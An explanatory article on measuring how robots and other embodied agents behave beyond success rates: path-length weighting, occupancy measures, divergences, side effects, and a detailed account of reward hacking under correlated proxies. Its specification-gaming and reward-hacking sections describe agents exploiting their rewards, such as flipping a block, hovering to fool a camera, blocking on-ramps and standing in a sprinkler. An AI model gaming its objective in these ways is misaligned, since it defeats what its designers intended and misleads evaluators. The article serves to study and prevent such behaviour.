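# Measuring how embodied agents behave, beyond their success rates

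## Embodied agents and what a success rate records

An embodied agent is a robot, a vehicle or a simulated body that senses its surroundings and acts in them. Examples include a self-driving car, a robot arm that sorts parcels, and a character that walks through the rooms of a simulated house. *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (Francis, Kitamura and colleagues, 2021), a survey of agents that follow written instructions, describes such an agent as one that both navigates its environment and interacts with it. Its behaviour is worth measuring because of this interaction. On the way to a goal, the agent brushes past furniture, picks things up and puts them down, and some of this matters to the people who live or work there.

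Researchers mostly score these agents by their success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completes its task. This rate doesn't record where the agent went, which method it used and how often, or what it disturbed on the way. Measuring those things requires a few terms, which one household task can introduce.

### Carrying a cup to a table

The household benchmark *HomeRobot* (2023) gives a robot instructions of a single form: move a named object from one piece of furniture to another, such as a cup from the kitchen counter to the dining table. At every moment the room is in some state, which includes the robot's joints, the cup and everything else that could move. The robot can't observe the state directly, so its policy uses camera images and readings from the robot's joints to choose an action, such as a small movement of the arm. The policy is the rule for choosing actions,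 and these days it is usually a trained network. It is written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, because the same policy may act differently on two visits to the same state.

An episode, or rollout, is one attempt from start to end. Its trajectory is the ordered record of its states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T$.

A benchmark's designers also have to decide what counts as success. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, defines success as a set of states bounded by geometric thresholds, such as how closely an object must line up with its target. For the cup, the set might hold every state in which the cup is on the table and the gripper has let go. Benchmarks differ a good deal in how strict their conditions are. In the contest that *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (2024) describes,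 the object could end up anywhere on top of the right kind of surface. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for a walking humanoid, has a stricter condition for plates. The robot must have released the plate, and the plate must touch the destination rack, close to a specified pose, for a full second.

The success rate over $N$ episodes is then

$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i,$$

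where $y_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ met the condition and 0 if it did not. If the robot delivers the cup in 15 of 20 episodes, the success rate is 0.75. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for instruction following, keeps failures and timeouts in the denominator, so a robot gains nothing by dithering until the clock runs out.

Long tasks often carry partial credit too. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest over 100 simulated household tasks, scores each episode by the fraction of goal conditions that hold. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report an average score of 0.446 for their entry, with full success in 27.3% of cases. The gap between the two figures is useful for judging how far the robot got, but both figures depend only on which goal conditions hold, not on how the robot brought them about.

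A success rate is often an imprecise estimate even of the one thing it measures. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), if a policy succeeds in all of 20 trials, the 95% interval for its true success rate still extends down to 83.2%, and distinguishing a rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 takes roughly 356 trials per policy.

### What drops out of the score

It can be hard to judge whether a robot succeeded. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recall watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate for some seconds above the table, put the cup down and tip it over. Two of the three observers thought it had failed and the third thought it had succeeded. Automatic checks can also be wrong. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), five of 200 simulated scenarios registered a success after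 about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a policy that does nothing would have scored 2.5%. The experimenters excluded those five and watched the recording of every remaining success, a sensible check that few people would do for thousands of episodes.

Even when every episode is judged correctly, a success rate doesn't record how the robot behaved. If the cup ends up on the table in 15 of 20 episodes, the score is 0.75 whether the robot went round the sofa or squeezed between the chairs, pushed a glass aside or scraped the table's edge, and gripped the cup by the handle or by the rim. The score is also the same whether the robot dropped the cup in the other five episodes or carried it safely to the wrong table.

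Kress-Gazit and colleagues report a real example similar to this one. Two policies had to put an energy bar on a wooden tray. One succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and the other in 14, a difference far too small to rank them. In six of its seven failures, the first policy missed the bar or dropped it early. The second picked up the bar in all 20 runs, but in its six failures it then moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. Someone working beside one of these robots might well prefer one kind of failure to the other. Collisions with other items did not count as failures.

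Successful runs also differ from one another. In the same laboratory's bowl-pushing task, one took 4 seconds with a smooth motion, and another took 15 because the arm went back and forth above the bowl before touching it. Across eight tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the policy with the highest success rate came first in only 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures, such as path length, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and collisions. They compared five policy designs, so chance alone would give about a fifth. A policy's success rate does seem to help predict the quality of its motion, but only a little. In their box-packing task, π0.5, a vision-language-action model (one that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions), succeeded in 54% of episodes. ACT, a smaller policy that learns by imitation, succeeded in 48%, with a quarter of the jerk and much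 shorter paths.

Researchers keep using success rates partly because they are easy to record. A simulator has to check only a few positions, and a person standing next to a real robot can tick a box, whereas measuring contact forces requires sensors and logging every displaced object requires someone to go through the video. Success rates also allow comparison between systems that have little else in common. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use them to compare trained networks with programs that coding agents wrote for the same humanoid.

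The best reason to report a success rate, though, is that robots are built to complete tasks. A robot that never leaves its charging dock wastes no distance and has a perfect safety record, but it does no work. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which argues for finer measures, reports a less extreme case, in which a policy scored 0.90 for smoothness on a rotation task that it completed only 10% of the time. Measures of behaviour are easy to misread without a success rate beside them.

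### An early repair: success weighted by path length

Navigation researchers ran into the problem early, because a robot that reaches the kitchen after touring the whole house has plainly done worse than one that went straight there. A working group, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, wanted a single summary number that would take account of this, and proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

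$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \, \min\left(1, \frac{L_i}{d_i}\right)$$

As before, $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. $L_i$ is the length of the shortest route to the goal, and $d_i$ is the distance the agent covered. A failure contributes 0, while a success contributes 1 if the agent took the shortest route and less the farther it travelled beyond that. The agent succeeds only if it signals that it is done while it is close enough to the goal, so merely passing near it is not enough.

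For example, a robot might run four episodes in which the shortest path to the table is 6 metres. It reaches the table after travelling 6, 8 and 12 metres in the first three, and never reaches it in the fourth. The episodes score 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. Success weighted by path length (SPL) is the average of these scores, 2.25/4 or about 0.56, while the success rate is 0.75.

The group's own examples show the weakness of SPL. An agent that succeeds half the time, taking the best route when it does, has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as it needs to. These would be very different robots to have in a house, but SPL doesn't distinguish them.

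Later work raised more problems with SPL. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes that SPL does not penalise turning on the spot, and that scores are not comparable between sets of short and long routes, since the same detour lowers the score less on a long route. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the shortest path is often not the fastest, and that SPL rewards tight turns around obstacles. One could add that SPL penalises some considerate behaviour, since a robot that goes around a child's drawing on the floor scores lower than one that rolls over it.

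Even so, researchers still use SPL. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) treats it as a key metric, and *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026) adapts it to household chores by counting attempts at a skill instead of metres. Anderson and colleagues meant SPL to be used alongside other measures, and suggested also reporting contacts with obstacles, energy used, and the whole distribution of the path-length ratio.

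### States, actions, trajectories

Besides recording whether the robot succeeded, an evaluator can log the states it visited, the actions it took, or whole trajectories. States show where the robot went and what happened to the objects. Pooled over many episodes, they give the policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of time it spends in each state. Actions also show what the policy commanded in those states. For example, with the gripper closed on a cup, one policy may command a light squeeze and another the motor's full force.

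Pooled counts lose the order of events, which sometimes matters. Suppose the kitchen has a left and a right door into a hall, and the robot can approach the table from the window side or the wall side. In half its episodes, one policy leaves by the left door and goes to the window side. In the other half, it leaves by the right door and goes to the wall side. A second policy pairs the left door with the wall side and the right door with the window side, again in half its episodes each. The counts for each door and each side of the table are the same for both policies, and only the trajectories distinguish them.

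### More averages, or a distribution

Most attempts to go beyond success add columns to the results table, such as mean path length, mean duration and mean contact force. These columns help, but a single summary figure can hide rare episodes of high force. In an invented example, two robots each carry the cup 100 times. The first presses on the table with a peak force of 10 newtons in every episode, while the second presses with 5 newtons in 95 episodes and 105 newtons in the other five. The mean peak force is 10 newtons for both robots, and the median makes the second look gentler, at 5 newtons against 10.

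Averages of other quantities may never reveal the five blows. The maximum force would, and so would the share of episodes in which the force exceeded some limit, provided someone thought of the limit beforehand. The distribution of force, meaning how often each force occurred over the 100 episodes, includes the blows even if nobody thought to look for them. The same idea applied to everything a policy does gives its behavioural distribution, which is how often it produces each state, action or trajectory.

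But a small sample may contain no blows at all. If one episode in twenty ends in a blow, there is a 36% chance that 20 episodes contain none, and a 60% chance for 10 episodes. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 recent papers on real robots and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical and that none of the papers gave confidence intervals. With so few trials, the second robot would quite often appear to be the gentler of the two.

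Arkhangelskiy's own experiment has the same problem in real data, with time in place of force. Four policies moved objects between bins with a real arm, and the experiment recorded the full distribution of placement times. GR00T ranked first by the share of placements finished within 30 seconds, π0.5 by throughput relative to a human operator, and ACT by the chance of beating the human on a single placement. No test in the study could separate GR00T from π0.5, so their order should carry little weight. ACT's rise from third on throughput to first is more informative. It made more very quick placements but did worse over longer times, so its rank depends on which part of the curve one cares about. The curves include only times, not how hard the arm hit the bin.

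### Side effects and unintended strategies

People who look past the success rate are often looking for side effects, which are changes to the surroundings that the task did not require. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the stock example, in which a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase of water in its path. Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on what the task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) observes that an agent can avoid breaking a vase by taking a little longer to cross the room, but it has to break eggs to make an omelette.

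Comparing the room before and after the robot acts can give a misleading measure of its side effects. If someone takes an apple from the table while the robot is fetching the cup, the missing apple is counted as a side effect of the robot's actions. It is better to compare the final room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. This requires a simulator, because the same episode can't be rerun in a real kitchen.

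Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, add that side effects often do not interfere with the agent's task, and that designers find such side effects the hardest to anticipate. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, spreading the mess around the house.

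An agent uses an unintended strategy when it meets the success condition in a way the designers did not want or foresee. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 examples from artificial agents, many of them simulated. In one, an arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. In another, a person judged from camera images whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the agent learned to hover between the object and the camera. Both agents exploited a training reward, but agents can exploit a success condition in the same way. For example, a robot could toss the cup onto the table if the condition only requires the cup to be there.

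The flipped block was an unintended strategy that disturbed nothing else in the scene, so a search for side effects would have missed it. The robot that knocks over the vase causes a side effect, but it may well have moved its box exactly as its designers hoped. A robot that sweeps the dinner plates off the table to make room for the cup shows both an unintended strategy and a side effect. To find side effects, an evaluator needs a record of the surroundings, including things not mentioned in the task. Finding an unintended strategy requires comparing the trajectory with the method the designers had in mind. Some unintended strategies are welcome. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues put the flipped block on the same spectrum as move 37, the play by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts and helped it win, and they know of no objective way to separate the two. Measurement can establish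 that a robot does something unusual in 3% of its episodes, but people have to judge whether that is a problem.

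## Theory: what the distribution of visited states determines

Suppose we watch a robot for many episodes and tally only how much time it spends in each state and what it does there. From this tally we can work out the robot's average score on any task whose rewards add up step by step. We can do the same for any penalty that adds up this way, including penalties nobody had thought of when the robot ran. But the tally doesn't record the order of events, which matters for some harms.

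### Occupancy and expected return

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, a reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action $a$ in each state $s$. The return is the sum of these rewards along a trajectory. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

The occupancy measure discounts visits in the same way. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph on the mathematics of the field, defines it as

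$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1, so $d_\pi$ is a probability distribution. If we pick a moment at random, with early moments more likely than late ones, $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the robot is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at that moment. Some papers, such as *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026), omit the factor, so an entry can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$.

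Discounting is convenient for the theory, but an evaluator may not want it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the tenth step of an episode has 39% of the weight of the first, so a vase near the end of a route would matter less than one near the start. When episodes end, the evaluator can drop the discount and use the share of time steps spent in each state.

The link to return takes two lines. The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum, over all pairs $(s,a)$, of the chance of being in that pair times its reward. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, adding over $t$ and collecting the terms for each pair gives

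$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)\,R(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

where $J$ is the expected return, scaled by $1-\gamma$ so that it is an average reward per step.

Expected return depends on the policy and its environment only through $d_\pi$, and the reward only supplies the weights. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this separation, which lets one score a policy under a new reward without running it again. An evaluator could record a robot in May, learn in June that the hall rug is fragile, and compute the expected wear on the rug from the May records, but only if the recorded states show when the robot was on the rug.

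Conversely, a policy's expected returns under all rewards of this additive kind determine its occupancy exactly, because the expected return for a reward that is 1 at one pair $(s,a)$ and 0 elsewhere is the occupancy of that pair. A single expected return is one weighted sum of the occupancy, and a great many distributions give the same sum. A success rate is a sum of this sort, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so it leaves the occupancy almost entirely undetermined.

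If a policy is memoryless, meaning that it chooses its action from the current state alone, the occupancy even reveals the policy. One divides the time spent taking action $a$ in state $s$ by the total time spent in $s$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d_\pi(s,a')}.$$

*Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states this as a one-to-one correspondence, which is a standard textbook theorem. The correspondence doesn't hold for states the policy never reaches, because the fraction there is zero over zero. For example, if a robot has never been near a vase, its occupancy gives no information about how it would behave beside one.

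### Two routes and a vase

A robot can carry a cup to the table by route A or route B. Each route crosses ten cells of floor, the robot spends one time step in each cell, and the routes have four cells in common. Policy 1 always takes route A. Policy 2 takes each route half the time. Both deliver the cup in every episode, and in the same ten steps, so neither the success rate nor SPL can distinguish them. Their occupancies do differ:

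| Cells | Number of cells | Policy 1: share of time in each | Policy 2: share of time in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both routes | 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| On route A only | 6 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| On route B only | 6 | 0 | 0.05 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(6 \times 0.05 + 6 \times 0.05) = 0.3$.

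Suppose a cell that only route B crosses contains a vase, which the robot breaks whenever it passes. With a penalty of 1 per broken vase, policy 2 has an expected penalty of 0.05 per step, or 0.5 per ten-step episode, and policy 1 has none. The expected penalty for a vase in any cell can be calculated from the same table, so the visits can be recorded without knowing about the vase.

The distance of 0.3 doesn't determine that answer. It would still be 0.3 if the vase were on route A's own cells, and then policy 1 would break a vase in every episode and policy 2 in every other episode. A divergence, a number for how far apart two distributions are, can show that two robots behave differently. Finding out which one does more damage requires looking at which cells each robot visits.

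### Four divergences and when each misleads

Total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of states. In the example, that set is the six cells of route B, which have probability 0.3 under policy 2 and 0 under policy 1. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* also gives total variation as half the largest possible gap in expected reward when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The two policies' expected rewards can therefore differ by at most 0.6 per step, and a reward of 1 on route A's own cells and −1 on route B's reaches that limit. A small total variation distance thus limits how much two policies can differ in any bounded harm, though the limit is less reassuring when one rare state is a thousand times worse than the rest. Some papers define total variation as twice this quantity, so they would report the 0.3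 here as 0.6.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios of probabilities where total variation uses differences, and the chi-squared divergence squares the differences before scaling them:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}, \qquad \chi^2(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x \frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{Q(x)}.$$

Neither KL nor chi-squared is symmetric. With policy 1 as $P$ and policy 2 as $Q$, KL is $0.6 \ln 2$, or about 0.42, and chi-squared is 0.6. Twice the squared total variation (TV) is 0.18, so these values fit the general inequality $2\,\text{TV}^2 \le \text{KL} \le \chi^2$, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* quotes. With the roles swapped, both divergences are infinite, because policy 2 visits cells that policy 1 never enters. *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) gives the rule for KL, which is infinite whenever $P$ has probability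 somewhere that $Q$ has none.

That makes both of them sensitive to very small probabilities. Suppose that policy 1 occasionally takes route B after all, and compare policy 2 with it:

| How often policy 1 takes route B | Total variation | KL (policy 2 from policy 1) | Chi-squared (policy 2 from policy 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.300 | infinite | infinite |
| Once in 1,000 episodes | 0.299 | 1.66 | 150 |
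| Once in 100 episodes | 0.294 | 0.97 | 14.6 |

Policy 1's behavior hardly changes from one row to the next, but chi-squared changes tenfold between the last two rows. With real data the problem is worse. A policy that takes route B in 1% of episodes has an 82% chance of never taking it in 20 episodes. An evaluator who then divides by the observed count of zero gets an infinite divergence only because there were too few episodes. People often add a small constant to every cell to avoid this, but then the result depends on the constant.

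Total variation stays finite, but like KL and chi-squared, it ignores how far apart the visited places are. If a robot drives down a corridor five centimetres to the left of last week's path, and the evaluator divides the floor into one-centimetre cells, the two paths share no cells. Total variation is then 1, its maximum, just as it would be if the robot had gone to another building. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses shifted distributions like these to argue for the Wasserstein distance.

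Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. In the corridor example, it is five centimetres. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a report on evaluating AI in physics, notes that it stays meaningful when the distributions don't overlap. In the two-route example, 0.3 of the probability has to move. If the rearrangement that takes the least work moves it two metres on average, the Wasserstein distance is 0.6 metres. If the routes were twice as far apart, the Wasserstein distance would double, while total variation would stay at 0.3.

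The difficulty is choosing the ground distance, the distance between any two individual states. For positions on a floor, metres seem natural. For the full state of a household robot, somebody has to decide how many degrees of elbow rotation equal a centimetre of travel. Even on a floor, straight-line distance can mislead, since two points on either side of a wall may be ten centimetres apart but a long drive from each other. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a state that is close to one of the expert's states in a straight line, but from which the agent can't reach it. Their method uses a small set of random movements to learn a distance that reflects which states lead to which.

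Their distance helps a robot to imitate an expert, but it wasn't designed to find side effects. Knocking over a vase may move it only twenty centimetres. Measured in metres, a robot that does this could be closer to a careful robot than two robots taking different harmless routes around a sofa are to each other. Total variation also depends on a choice of distance between states. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) shows that it equals the Wasserstein distance when the distance between any two different states is set to 1. Under that choice, a position five centimetres to the left is as far away as the bottom of the stairs.

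### Reward hacking as a departure from a reference policy

A divergence is easier to interpret when one of the two policies is a reference policy, meaning that of a human, demonstrator or trusted agent used as the standard of comparison. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a reference policy to explain reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote but does badly at what they wanted.

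Designers rarely have the true reward $R$, so they train on a proxy $\tilde R$. They usually choose the proxy because it goes along with the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues make that precise with a reference policy, which they call the base policy $\pi_b$. A proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, over states and actions drawn from the base policy's occupancy, is $r > 0$:

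$$\mathbb{E}_{d_{\pi_b}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_b,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_b,R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r.$$

Here $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy.

Their traffic simulation shows how this happens. A few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so the proxy is sensible. But cars trained to maximise average speed learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps traffic flowing freely on the motorway while the drivers behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers rarely block an on-ramp indefinitely, so the correlation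 seen in their driving doesn't cover this case.

If a policy gets into trouble by visiting states where the correlation was never tested, then limiting how far its occupancy moves should limit the trouble. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound to this effect. Let $g$ be the new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy, in units of $\sigma_R$, and let $\tilde g$ be its gain in the proxy, in units of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. Then

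$$g \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(d_\pi \,\|\, d_{\pi_b})}\right).$$

The designer can measure $\tilde g$. The bound deducts from it an amount that grows with the chi-squared divergence between the occupancies.

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The residual is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for, and it has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of occupancy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So the residual can contribute at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ to the gain in the proxy, and the rest of the gain must come from the true reward.

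For example, suppose $r = 0.8$ and a policy improves the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations. If the chi-squared divergence is 0.25, at most 0.3 of the gain is spurious, so the true reward must have risen by at least $(0.4-0.3)/0.8 = 0.125$ standard deviations. If the divergence is 1, up to 0.6 could be spurious. The lower bound on the change in true reward is then −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen.

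### Why comparing actions is not enough

Comparing what two policies do in the same state is much easier than comparing the states they reach. Chatbot developers compare actions when they penalise a model during training for choosing words differently from an earlier version. For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this method can miss reward hacking, because small differences in action accumulate. In their simulation of a diabetic patient, the proxy reward gives weight to the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

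The same thing could happen to a robot working on a landing at the top of a staircase. Suppose the base policy has a 1% chance per step of drifting onto the stairs, from which the robot can't return, and a new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their actions on the landing is only about 0.004. After 100 steps, however, the robot is still on the landing in 37% of episodes under the base policy and 13% under the new one. Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that no penalty from a broad family of action divergences can guarantee an improvement in true reward. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that such penalties usually fail.

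They compared both kinds of penalty in four simulations where the distinction matters: the traffic, the diabetic patient, a pandemic and a grid of tomato plants. In the pandemic, the policy sets lockdowns and the proxy ignores the political damage they cause. In the tomato grid, a robot earns true reward for watering plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using chi-squared penalties. The occupancy penalty covers both states and actions.

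| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, action penalty | Proxy, occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, all four policies hacked the proxy and did worse than the base policy, in some cases by a factor of eight or more. The occupancy penalty beat the action penalty every time, though only narrowly in traffic. The difference was clearest in glucose, where the action penalty gave no improvement over the base policy, while the occupancy penalty achieved 86% of what training on the true reward did. In the pandemic it achieved only 11%. Staying close to a mediocre base policy prevents disasters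 but rules out most of the better policies. The tomato robot outscored the one trained on the true reward, so the last column isn't a strict upper limit.

The choice of variables in the occupancy also matters. In the traffic task, a penalty on states alone gave −2.18, barely better than the base policy and much worse than the action penalty.

These results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the experimenters used the true reward to choose the strength of each. A follow-up paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), points out that nobody could do that in practice. None of the simulations involves a robot touching anything, and the traffic simulation is the closest to a real embodied agent.

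### What the bound needs

The bound needs a good reference policy. Reward hacking here means doing worse than that policy, so if the reference policy already breaks a vase every day, an agent that does the same isn't hacking. The designer also needs to know $r$, but it depends on the true reward, which they don't have. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose $r$, so they tried several values in each simulation and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

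The bound also assumes that the new policy never visits a state-action pair that the base policy doesn't. In the two-route example, suppose policy 1 is the base policy. It never encounters the vase, so a proxy that rewards only delivering the cup agrees perfectly with a true reward that also counts broken vases. Policy 2 scores just as well on the proxy but breaks a vase in half its episodes. The bound doesn't apply to policy 2, because it visits state-action pairs that policy 1 never visits. Many side effects could well be like this, since people seldom hit the furniture when they demonstrate a task.

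Even where the bound applies, it may be too weak to help. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards without leaving familiar states, but the bound never guarantees any improvement.

Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the original method still visited some state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits. In theory the penalty for this should be enormous, but a neural network has to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each pair, and the original method trained this network too little. Training it more thoroughly reduced the visits considerably. Liu and colleagues also changed the objective so that the agent is trained against the worst reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy, which improved worst-case returns. But on pairs that the reference policy never visits, the correlation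 doesn't limit how bad that reward can be. They therefore excluded trajectories that entered such pairs from their scores and reported the time spent there separately. Evaluators could usefully report the share of time spent in unfamiliar states even if they train nothing, because measuring it also shows them which states to check.

### Two forks: what occupancy leaves out

Occupancy doesn't show whether a policy's choices within an episode are correlated. Suppose a robot comes to two forks in turn, the left and right corridors rejoin after each fork, and all the corridors are the same length. One policy goes left at both forks in half its episodes and right at both in the other half. Another policy chooses independently at each fork, with even odds. Both policies have the same occupancy because each takes any given corridor with probability one half.

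Under either policy, the robot visits each corridor in half its episodes and reaches it at the same time step, so the occupancies are identical, with or without discounting, and all the divergences above are zero. The trajectories differ, because the first policy produces two, each with probability one half, while the second produces four, each with probability one quarter.

This is consistent with the correspondence between occupancy and policy, which holds only for memoryless policies. The first policy needs memory because it has to match its first choice at the second fork, where the recorded state is the same whichever way the robot came. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that practically every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy. Here, the independent policy is the counterpart of the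 matched one. The counterpart can produce every trajectory that the original can, but it may also produce others.

The paper's example has a single state, in which the agent repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. A robot might, for example, hold a cup under a running tap for exactly nine seconds. Its memoryless counterpart has a one-in-ten chance of stopping each second, so it also holds the cup there for nine seconds on average. But in 12% of episodes it is still holding the cup there after 20 seconds, by which time the cup may have overflowed. The two occupancies are equal if the recorded state is only "cup under tap", but they differ if it includes the water level.

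The forks show how such differences can matter for side effects. If each of the two left corridors contains a vase, both policies break one vase per episode on average, as the return identity implies. But the matched policy breaks either both vases or neither, so half its episodes are free of damage, compared with a quarter for the independent policy. Someone who cares only about the average number of broken vases should be indifferent between the two policies, while someone who wants as many undamaged episodes as possible should prefer the matched policy.

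Sometimes the harm depends entirely on the order in which a robot visits places. Suppose there is wet paint on the floor of the first left corridor and a carpet in the second right corridor. The matched policy never goes from the paint to the carpet, but the independent policy does so in a quarter of its episodes. No penalty on being in the paint or on the carpet can distinguish the two policies, because both spend the same time in each place. A real example is the vacuum cleaner that spread animal faeces around a house. It was supposed to clean all those rooms, and it did damage only because it had driven through the faeces first.

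Adding the relevant history to the state, such as whether the wheels have paint on them, solves this problem. The independent policy then sometimes visits the state "on the carpet with painted wheels" and the matched policy never does, so an ordinary additive penalty works again. However, someone has to anticipate that paint matters. Recording the entire history would avoid the need for foresight, but ten two-way forks produce 1,024 possible histories, and a few dozen episodes would leave nearly all of them unobserved.

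A less drastic option is to keep a separate tally of visited states for each episode. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) studies the distribution of these per-episode occupancies. Its example is a T-shaped maze in which a policy turns back in a sixth of episodes, goes right in half and goes left in a third. The distribution keeps these three behaviours separate instead of averaging them together as the ordinary occupancy does. The paper proves that it determines the distribution of returns under any deterministic reward, not just the average return, so it would reveal that one of the fork policies breaks vases in pairs.

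Separate tallies also show which outcomes occur together. Mohammadi, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation*, observe that policies with the same average return can differ in the joint distribution of several outcomes. For example, two delivery robots might have the same average speed and the same average number of collisions, but one has collisions across all its episodes while the other has them mostly in its fastest episodes.

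Without discounting, even a per-episode tally of visited states doesn't record the order of the visits. A robot that crosses the carpet and then the paint has the same tally as one that crosses the paint first and leaves marks on the carpet, so the trajectory is needed to distinguish them.

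## Maps of where agents go

Occupancy is a theoretical quantity, so evaluators have to estimate it from a log of the agent's positions. They usually present the estimate as a visitation map, which shows how often the agent visited each part of its surroundings. A heatmap is a visitation map that shows these frequencies as colours.

### Making a map

The evaluator first chooses which features of the state to map. For a robot on wheels, these are usually the two coordinates of its base on the floor. Everything else in the log drops out at this point, including the position of the arm, the speed and whatever the gripper is holding. The evaluator then divides the floor into cells, counts the readings in each cell and divides by the total number of readings $n$:

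$$\hat d(c) = \frac{\text{number of readings in cell } c}{n}.$$

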